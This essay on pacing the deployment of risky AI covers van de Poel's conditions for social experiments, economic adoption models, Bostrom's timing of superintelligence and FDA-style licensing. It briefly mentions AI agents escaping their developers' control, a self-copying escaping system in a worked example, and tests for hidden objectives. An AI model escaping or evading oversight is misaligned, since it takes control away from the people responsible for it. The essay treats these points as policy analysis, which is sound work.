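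To find suitable conditions, he went through three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule. He sorted their requirements under four principles from medical ethics and adapted them to technology.

Seven of the resulting conditions concern *avoiding harm*, and most of these affect timing:

- Before introducing a technology, its developers must exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about its risks, such as laboratory and field tests.
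- They must contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible.
- They must increase use deliberately, in steps that limit the damage and improve what people learn.
- Somebody must monitor the effects, and those in charge must be able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
- The arrangement must stay flexible and avoid making society dependent on one technology, which is van de Poel's response to the Collingridge dilemma.

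The remaining condition in this group is to avoid experiments that weaken society's ability to cope with surprises, an idea he takes from Wildavsky.

*Doing good* requires a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility, including for stopping the experiment. Van de Poel does not ask developers to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can calculate either at this stage. *Respect for autonomy* means informing the people exposed, obtaining approval from a democratically legitimate body, and letting people influence the experiment and leave it. *Justice* requires protecting vulnerable people, sharing risks and benefits fairly, and reversing harm or compensating for it.

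Van de Poel regards these conditions as duties that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he warns against using them as a checklist. This is sensible for a framework meant to cover everything from sunscreen to nuclear power, but it also makes the conditions easy to evade, because a company that wants to deploy quickly can usually find a moral reason to do so.

Some critics object to calling a product launch an experiment. Mollen reports that Peterson considers the label irrelevant, and that others think it stretches the word too far to be useful. They have a point, because many launches lack the record of results that a proper experiment requires. But the conditions do not depend on the label, because the possibility that a technology will harm people in unknown ways is itself a reason to start small and watch closely.

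### A medical chatbot, one step at a time

Suppose a health service is considering a chatbot that tells patients whether to go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home. Patients now phone a nurse for this advice. The case and its numbers are invented.

The service first tests the chatbot without patients, by running it on old records where the outcome is known and by hiring actors to describe symptoms badly. It should move on to a clinic trial only if the chatbot misses emergencies no more often than nurses do on the same cases. If the chatbot does worse, a trial would expose patients to risk to learn something the service already knows.

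The next step is to try the chatbot in one clinic. Patients know that they are using a chatbot and can phone a nurse instead. A nurse reads every answer before the patient sees it and can catch bad ones, which limits the harm. The trial can also show what old records cannot, such as whether patients leave out embarrassing symptoms or rephrase a question until they get a reassuring answer, and whether nurses start approving answers without reading them. The service should expand if errors are rare and the nurses catch them. It should stop if the chatbot misses emergencies that nurses on the phone would have recognised, or if the nurses have stopped checking.

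A good result from one clinic is weaker evidence than it seems, because rare errors may not show up there. If the chatbot misses an emergency once in 2,000 conversations on average, a clinic with 1,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of seeing no misses. At the same rate, there would be about 50 misses in a region with 100,000 conversations and about 5,000 in a country with 10 million. Expanding the service is therefore necessary to learn about rare errors, but it also causes more of them.

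In the region, nurses can no longer read every conversation, so they check a random sample and all those that mention a dangerous symptom, such as chest pain. The service also compares the chatbot's advice with later hospital admissions. Because the population is more varied, the chatbot may work well for most people but badly for those who are old or who write in a second language. If so, the service should withdraw it from those groups, even if its average performance is good, because making them bear the risk for everyone else would violate van de Poel's conditions on justice. The service should also set a limit on serious misses before the trial, since a limit chosen afterwards is too easy to adjust to the results, and stop the trial altogether if misses exceed it.

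A government answerable to voters should approve the chatbot before it goes national. The chance that it will injure a particular patient is fairly well known by now, and the main danger is dependence. If the service closes its phone lines, one fault could affect the whole country, with no nurses available to replace the chatbot. Wildavsky's letter supports caution here, because he defended nuclear power but wrote that he would want to limit it if it were about to dominate the energy industry. The service should therefore keep some phone lines open and switch the chatbot off for a few days to see whether patients still get help. If they don't, it should delay expansion until they do.

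The experiment is also hard to adapt at every step. According to Mollen, organisations that pay for access to a language model often cannot change it, and even its developer cannot easily redesign it in response to one bad outcome, the way a manufacturer might redesign a toaster. For the health service, adapting the experiment will mostly mean restricting the chatbot or withdrawing it. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the evidence from the clinic concerns a product that patients no longer use. The service should then test the new version on the old records, and probably in the clinic again.

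### Consent, speed and withdrawal

People exposed to a new technology rarely consent to it. An engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the test for such experiments. Van de Poel rejects this test because it would let a single person's refusal block a technology, an objection that also applies to the consent argument against superintelligence. Developers also often cannot identify everyone affected, and they cannot give people information that nobody has yet. Instead of consent, he proposes that people be informed, that the experiment be approved democratically, and that people have the right to leave it.

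These substitutes work well for the chatbot's users, who can phone a nurse instead. They work less well for someone who waits longer in an emergency department because the chatbot has sent too many healthy people there. That person can object as a voter but cannot leave the experiment. Mollen raises a similar problem about AI systems at work or in government offices, which people cannot easily avoid. The conditions therefore answer the objection for people who can refuse, but offer everyone else only political representation and some protection against unfair treatment.

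In practice, many people do not get even that. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation, with no formal mechanism for considering potential harms. Mollen notes that the European Union's AI Act does require informed consent when developers test high-risk systems in real conditions outside regulatory sandboxes (officially supervised test schemes). This gives participants more control than van de Poel's conditions do, but developers will struggle to get consent from people they cannot identify.

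Another objection to Van de Poel's conditions is that digital products spread quickly. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to Wang (2023). The conditions rule out a launch like that, and a company that runs a model on its own servers could easily comply by limiting the number of accounts. The conditions therefore answer this objection if somebody enforces them, but they cannot help once a developer has published a model's weights.

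Gradual expansion works best when the harm also grows gradually, because it can miss effects that appear only above a certain scale. Teachers can carry on as before if a few students use a chatbot to write their essays, but if nearly all of them do, essays stop measuring what students know. A trial in one school might give some warning of this, but a trial with one student in each school would give almost none.

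The conditions are weakest on withdrawal. Van de Poel requires those in charge to be willing to stop the experiment, but a company with paying customers may become unwilling, and so may a hospital that has dismissed the staff it would need if it stopped. Mollen warns that public bodies can become locked into commercial systems they started out testing. Calling a product experimental does not prevent this, and products with that label can quickly become part of many others. Santa Clara University's *This Is an Experimental Blog Post* cites a report in which Google employees said their leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of products called "experiments".

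One remedy is to give the health service permission for only a year, so that the chatbot stops unless the government renews it. Van de Poel's conditions require somebody to be responsible for stopping, but they do not say what happens if that person does nothing. An expiry date would fill that gap, although a government that depends on the chatbot will probably renew it anyway. Keeping the phone lines open matters more, because it keeps refusal possible.

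None of this helps with a failure that nobody survives. Van de Poel's last condition is compensation where harm is irreversible, which can help an injured patient but not a dead one. He warns that vivid but unlikely scenarios, such as the "grey goo" of tiny self-copying robots that consume the planet, distract people from more important problems. Mollen suggests that worries about superintelligence might belong in the same category. That view is harder to defend now that AI agents have escaped their developers' control. Wildavsky acknowledges the limit of his own method in his letter: people anticipate risks from experience or from theory, and "only theory is left" if experience is unsafe.

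## Economic models of when to adopt a risky technology

Wildavsky's advice to try things and recover from mistakes works only while recovery is possible. Economists have built that condition into formal models. The models are crude, but they show which assumptions lead to which advice.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, all initially using an old technology. A new technology improves faster but may be harmful. If it is, a disaster will strike at an unpredictable date, and every sector using the new technology will then suffer damage year after year. Some of those sectors will be unable to switch back. The paper gives the example of secondary education, where removing chatbots may be impossible even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

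The results also depend on two assumptions: that damage grows with the technology's abilities, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation, and that people learn about the danger by waiting, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. With the model's figures, an initial 20% chance of harm falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and 3% after forty.

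A planner acting for society should switch a sector to the new technology when:

*gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance that the sector gets stuck × lasting loss if it does*

At first the new technology is hardly better than the old one, so the planner waits. Over time its advantage grows and a disaster becomes less likely, so the planner adopts it in the least dangerous sectors first and the rest later. Adoption is slow to begin with and speeds up once a disaster seems unlikely.

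The planner in this model is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average outcome and gives no extra weight to the worst case. She waits because a sector that adopts the new technology may be unable to switch back, whereas one that holds off can still adopt it later. Her caution therefore doesn't depend on the precautionary principle. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. It exists only if people will learn something while they wait and can act on it.

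In the paper's numerical example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

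Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly, because a stuck sector incurs losses forever and those losses grow as the technology improves. The example discounts the future at 4% a year, so damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% annually has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

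This result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. If people could repair a stuck sector after 20 years, the two figures would be about 17 and 20, and faster growth would add little to the danger. The result also depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than what the sector produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be faster when growth is faster, though still gradual.

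In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption without correcting the order. The paper therefore suggests banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it. It calls this form of phased access a regulatory sandbox, using the term more loosely than usual, and notes a similar idea in the European Union's separate rules for high-risk uses.

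### Gans's reply

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn nothing from using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that they do. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to use AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of that period equals AI's use as a share of full use, so it is 50% at half of full use and zero if AI isn't used.

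Suppose, using invented numbers, that full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 a period, and that a harmful technology also does 30 of damage a period. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt the technology only if the chance that it is harmful, *p*, were below one third. A planner who can learn whether it is harmful by using it for one period, and can then stop, expects 10 − 30*p* in the first period and 10(1 − *p*) in the second. The total is positive as long as *p* is below one half. If *p* is between one third and one half, she expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to find out whether the technology is harmful. Since waiting teaches her nothing, the ability to learn favours faster adoption.

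The result is more mixed if she can't reduce use later. With a 30% chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt fully, but one who can learn should start at about 58% of full scale. With a 35% chance, the first planner would refuse, and the second should start at about 46%. Learning makes the optimist more careful and the pessimist bolder. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript misprints two of the general formulas, so these figures come from the payoffs behind them.)

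The table shows how learning changes the best level of use in the first period, relative to the best level for a planner who learns nothing. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology without learning.

| | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only by using AI | More use | Optimist: less use. Pessimist: more, unless very pessimistic |
| People learn just by waiting | No change | Optimist: less use. Pessimist: no change |

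Gans's case for accelerating adoption assumes that people learn about a technology's risks by using it and that adoption can be reversed, while Acemoglu and Lensman's case assumes neither. Of the two assumptions, only learning through use is a reason to speed up, though reversibility strengthens that reason.

The better assumption depends on the type of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend theirs by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They concede that early use might reveal something about the harms, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and lost jobs as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans focuses on such familiar harms and largely sets aside catastrophes, so his paper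 gives little support for rushing to adopt a technology that might cause one.

Society may also be able to stop using a technology without being able to undo its harm. Business & Finance gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Their use was reversible, since governments eventually banned both, but the bans came after people had suffered lead poisoning and the ozone layer had thinned.

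Gans also notes that countries can learn from each other's use of AI. Each has a reason to wait for others to use it first, so together they may experiment too little. A government that has prepared to limit damage from AI, for example by investing in cybersecurity, gains less from discovering a harm early.

*Technology Speed Limits* responds to both models with a rule for regulators who do not know how harms will come to light. It shows that a speed limit that adapts over time gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about the dangers, according to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

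### A worked example

An invented example shows how far the answer moves when the assumptions change. A government must decide how to use a technology over two periods. Full use is worth 10 a period if the technology is harmless. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case full use brings no benefit and costs 300 in total, whether it lasts one period or two. The government has four options:

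- **Deploy fully now.** The average result is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = **−12**.
- **Wait one period for tests that catch 60% of harmful cases.** A harmless technology is then useful for only one period, and the tests miss four harmful cases in ten: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 300 = **−3**.
- **Start at a tenth of full scale.** Harm is in proportion to use, and the government sees it and stops. A harmless technology brings 1 in the first period and 10 in the second: 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 30 = **6.9**.
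- **Never deploy.** The result is **0**.

Starting small is better than full deployment because it avoids 27 of expected harm and gives up only 8.1 of expected benefit. The difference, 18.9, is what the government gains by being able to stop.

Now suppose that any use triggers the whole loss, as it might if the danger were a system that escapes and copies itself. The small start then has an expected value of 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 300 = −20.1, which is worse than full deployment because the government runs the same risk for less benefit. The government should refuse the technology unless the tests improve. Waiting has a positive expected value only if the tests catch more than 70% of harmful cases. If harm is instead proportional to use, they must catch more than 93% before waiting is better than the small start.

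If the chance of harm and the size of the loss are held fixed, the choice between starting small, waiting and refusing the technology depends on whether harm grows with exposure and how good the tests are. Nobody can claim a 93% success rate for tests that look for hidden objectives.

Starting small also requires the harm to be visible during the trial. If the trial misses it, the government expands and suffers the full 300. If harm is proportional to use, the trial must reveal a harmful technology about 74% of the time to break even. A trial in one clinic can reveal common faults in a medical chatbot that reliably, but probably not rare ones.

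The same example can also favour Gans's conclusion. Suppose that each period of full use causes 150 of harm if the technology is harmful, that stopping after the first period prevents the second 150, and that the chance of discovering the harm equals the fraction of full use. Full use then always reveals the harm in time to prevent half of it, so the expected value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3. If the technology is harmful, starting at a tenth of full use causes 15 of harm in the first period, and nine times out of ten the government notices nothing and expands use, causing another 150. The expected value is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × (15 + 0.9 × 150) = −5.1. The cautious-looking policy does worse here because a small trial is unlikely to reveal the harm.

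The example leaves out false alarms, rivals and discounting. If the tests also rejected a fifth of harmless technologies, waiting would be worth −4.8 instead of −3. A rival who deployed anyway could make refusal worth less than 0, since the harm might cross borders. Discounting would make waiting less attractive by reducing the value of benefits that arrive in the second period. In the original example, full deployment is best only if the chance of harm is below about 3%.

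### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In these models, the only loss from waiting is forgone output. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, however, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts the deaths that occur during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

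The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call *person-affecting*. It assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

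That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk, it may be better to wait, but people die in the meantime, at about 2.5% a year in the model. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is then about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because another year of research would then save roughly as many people as would die during the year.

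If research is very slow, the best launch date in the model is earlier, because waiting reduces the risk very little. For example, if the risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it a year, it is best to launch immediately.

Bostrom finds that the best delays are usually modest, but some are very sensitive to the assumptions. In the case just described, counting each future year of life as worth 3% less than the year before changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Also assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good changes it back to launching immediately. Nobody knows how good that life would be, so the model gives little guidance in such cases.

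The best launch date also differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. He also thinks that giving priority to the worst-off would make the best date earlier.

### The case for a short pause late in development

Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system that is ready to launch, then slow down before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers can study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. Progress then slows again once they have solved the easiest problems. A pause just before full deployment would therefore improve safety more than a pause of the same length years earlier.

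In one of Bostrom's scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages of research ends, so the lengths largely reflect Bostrom's assumptions and are less convincing than the general argument for pausing late.

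Bostrom also considers tests that give information about the system's safety. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and delay if it keeps failing. Tests raise the expected value in all eight of his scenarios, but they make the average launch earlier in some and later in others. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

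A pause can also backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. It may push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause for extra precautions while it is still ahead, since such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which is shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his model.

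Gan examines whether a regulator could limit both the danger and the delay without knowing how productive safety research is. The scenario uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. To keep the monthly risk near 1%, researchers would have to halve the danger from the final model almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all of a company's computing power. Development can last at most 30 months before a rival might catch up, so both limits can hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

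Under Gan's main policy, the company spends its first months entirely on safety research and then develops the technology at the normal pace, which by then takes a smaller share of its growing computing power. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan agrees that later research may be more productive, but points out that a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the limit. Bostrom's advice to reach the harbour quickly is therefore safe only if the systems built along the way are not too dangerous.

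### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

A longer life expectancy does not make a gamble morally acceptable. The same arithmetic would favour killing 97% of humanity at random if the other 3% could then live for 1,400 years, since the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people could otherwise expect. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. Bostrom can answer that the 97% figure describes life expectancy and is not a recommendation, and that deliberately killing people is different from allowing a risky technology to proceed. Both answers are fair, but by giving them he would concede that something besides expected years of life must settle the question.

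Jan Kulveit, in a comment on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that the paper's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate. Kulveit points out that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and even to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* makes the related complaint that Bostrom never mentions consent, and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

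Other commenters question the outcomes Bostrom compares. One points out that a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people might leave everyone else in inescapable servitude, which could be worse than death. If so, the acceptable risk is lower than the model implies. Another asks why ordinary medical research, which might also extend lives, appears only as a side case. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

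The most important omission from Bostrom's analysis is future people. He defends it by saying that he set out to explore one moral view, which he does not endorse all things considered but which might form part of a more plausible one. He also notes that his earlier work counted future generations, and that counting them can make even very long delays best if they make extinction less likely. Haggstrom regards the disclaimer as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion that policymakers may take literally.

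A serious argument for the person-affecting view is that someone who is never born does not miss anything, so extinction is a loss only for the people who die in it. Helping people who exist also seems a stronger duty than creating happy people. But few people accept the view's implication that there would be little to regret in humanity dying out if everyone alive became infertile but lived happily to the end.

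Defenders of this view can reply that existing people would mind very much if humanity ended, and that their wishes count. This makes the view more plausible but undermines Bostrom's result, because his calculation leaves out the wish for humanity to continue. He does consider people's concern for their relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the old care about their grandchildren and the young about their parents. The wish for humanity to continue is not offset in this way.

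Counting future people favors a longer wait because humanity can survive a delay that individuals cannot. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, but that the only aim is for humanity to reach a safe superintelligence and the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year. By the same method, it is best to wait until the risk from AI is just under 1%, which takes about 29 years instead of eight months. This assumes that research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate for three decades, which Bostrom doubts. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing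 to accept a higher risk.

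## Drug approval as a model for licensing AI

In the economic models, starting small was the best policy if harm grew with use and people could see it in time. Drug regulation makes small starts compulsory. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines. Its approval is a licence, which is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Advocates of licensing AI often cite the FDA as their model, though economists have debated the downsides of its caution since the 1970s.

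### How the FDA approves a drug

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on. A new drug passes through five stages:

1. The company tests the substance in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It sends the FDA a plan for trials on people, which the agency can change or stop.
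3. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials, which are larger, test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients.
4. The company submits its evidence, and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug.
5. After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and inspects factories. It can order more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug.

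Drug approval puts oversight first, because a drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it. Exposure is still phased, since trials start with a few volunteers and grow to perhaps several thousand patients before the drug can reach the public. The hypothetical medical chatbot followed a similar path, but no law required the health service to stop between steps.

The FDA's power to refuse approval also improves testing. Companies follow its rules for trials because they need the results to get approval, and they behave well because they will want approval for their next drug too. The last stage, after approval, is weaker because a company that is already selling its drug has less reason to hurry. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

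### From 1906 to thalidomide

The FDA's powers grew in steps. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale. From 1938, manufacturers had to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period that could be extended to 180.

Thalidomide, a sedative, never went on sale in the United States, because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, judged the testing inadequate and blocked it under the 1938 law. It still harmed Americans, because companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and doctors had no legal duty to tell them it was experimental. Ten deformed babies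 were born to women who took these tablets in early pregnancy.

Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris amendments of 1962. These put human trials under FDA supervision, required patients' consent and removed the deadline, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected in time. They also required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, an idea that came from earlier Senate hearings about overpriced drugs of doubtful value. The paperwork grew. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

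### What the 1962 rules cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model, based mainly on the size of the drug market, predicted about 41 a year without the 1962 amendments, so he attributed the whole fall to them. A comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

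A fall in the number of new drugs would be welcome if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before the 1962 amendments, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors found out, but he saw little sign of this. Seidman reports Peltzman's estimates that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information and another $50 million in weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

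At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA answered that the number of important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's list of important drugs was subjective. Senators raised a stronger objection, that sales are a poor measure of a drug's value because doctors often prescribe badly. If doctors learn little from experience, steady sales do not show that a drug works, and Peltzman may have underestimated the waste on ineffective drugs. His paper also leaves out safety, so it is better evidence about the cost of proving that products work than about the cost of proving that they are safe, which most proposals for licensing AI would require.

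The pharmacologist William Wardell strengthened the case against the FDA by naming useful drugs that British patients could get and Americans could not. In 1974 an FDA official retracted the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing of value. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, which staff blamed on one official who distrusted drug companies. Regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious. The FDA commissioner then said that Congress had never held a hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, but had held too many to count into its approvals.

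### Wrongly approved and wrongly rejected drugs

A regulator can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. Trials conventionally limit the chance of the first error to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimize the total harm to patients from both errors. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual limit is too lenient for that disease.

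An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, shows where such numbers come from. On a scale where death counts as 1, it puts the average harm from a treatment's side effects at 0.07, the harm from pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and the harm from prostate cancer at 0.05. If these are the costs of the two errors, the regulator should approve a drug when, after the trial:

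*chance that the drug works > 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + harm from the disease)*

A drug for pancreatic cancer would need only a 9% chance of working to be approved, and a drug for prostate cancer would need 58%. The harm scores are crude, since every drug gets the same score for side effects. But the main point, that the right amount of caution depends on what happens to people if the regulator refuses approval, does not depend on the exact figures.

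The same rule becomes very strict if a wrong approval could be catastrophic. If wrongly releasing an AI model would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly holding it back, the regulator should approve it only if the chance that it is safe is above 99%. The harm scores for diseases come from health statistics, but nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model, so regulators cannot use the rule to work out how strict to be with AI.

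### Where AI fits the drug model badly

Proposals to license AI attracted attention in 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and the scientist Gary Marcus both recommended licensing to Congress. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published that July, was an influential early proposal for regulating the most capable models. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the laws and licensing bills debated today.

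Carpenter and Ezell ask whether the conditions that make drug approval work also hold for frontier models. One condition is that the product stays the same. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. But developers and their customers keep changing a model by training it further or connecting it to other software, which can make it more dangerous. The regulator could not keep up if every change needed a new approval, but if no changes did, the original approval would soon be out of date, as with the invented chatbot. The company that deploys a model also may not have built it, and may know too little about it to test it properly.

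Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common danger that doctors can define and measure, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it occurs. For AI, experts can list some possible disasters but can't give their probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests failed because nobody had included a large enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a regulator should not impose the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world, a view closer to Sunstein's than to Gardiner's.

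Harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, but harm from a model can spread to people in other countries who never used it. A national licence also gives little protection if developers can move to a country with laxer rules, so common international standards matter more for AI than for medicines. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States but moved towards the American ones, and many observers now consider Europe stricter.

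The drug model also depends on the assumption that a product does little harm before approval. A rejected drug usually goes unused, but someone could steal a rejected AI model or build a similar one. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs or for running big data centres, as well as for release. These added requirements would be harder to enforce than a ban on sales, because development is less visible. However, training the largest models takes a great deal of computing power, and the companies that supply it could report unusual use.

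### What AI regulators could borrow

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, but they do not rule out approval. The FDA took most of a century to develop, and it had inspectors and the power to remove drugs from the market long before it could veto new ones. AI regulators could similarly phase in licensing, starting with registration, reporting duties and a system for collecting incident reports, then using what they learn to develop standard tests.

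In some fields, the FDA approves most new drugs because they improve a stand-in measure, such as the size of a tumour, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities also use a stand-in, such as the ability to help build a weapon in place of an actual attack. Doctors can check later whether patients with smaller tumours did live longer, but nobody can check whether a test predicts a catastrophe in the same way without risking the catastrophe.

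The gradual approach has the same weakness, since drug regulation improved by learning from disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks from AI may leave no opportunity to learn and may call for stricter rules from the start.

### Making developers justify high-risk AI

The drug model fits better when the danger is familiar. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) focus mainly on AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, where discrimination and error are already well documented. They propose treating a high-risk system as unlawful until its developer shows that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction.

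Malgieri and Pasquale argue for putting the burden of proof on developers partly because developers know more about their systems than regulators do and usually have far more money. Large companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, and lawsuits take years. Late intervention can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023, some users who had become attached to it were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but they argue that a check before release would have spared it a choice between two harms.

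The proposed licence would cover particular uses of a system. Researchers have found, for example, that small tremors in how people move a computer mouse can indicate Parkinson's disease. A clinic could get a licence to use this for early diagnosis, but a company could not get one to discriminate against sick people. Licensing by use makes it clearer what the regulator is approving, and a developer can often produce the evidence needed, for instance by measuring how error rates differ between groups. However, this approach does not help with a general model whose dangerous uses are unknown.

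Malgieri and Pasquale admit that their standard may look unworkable when so many companies already use AI. They would apply it first to the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps to systems that affect more than a million people, and extend it gradually. Even this proposal for oversight before deployment is therefore partly phased in, and a small company could go on selling a harmful system until the later phases begin. They recognise this problem and suggest lighter duties for small firms instead of exemptions.

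### Objections that apply to any licence

The FDA comparison returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release. Two think-tank writers objected: Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, for the American Enterprise Institute, and Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, for the Center for Data Innovation. (Some critics say that voluntary review in the United States already amounts to a hidden licence.)

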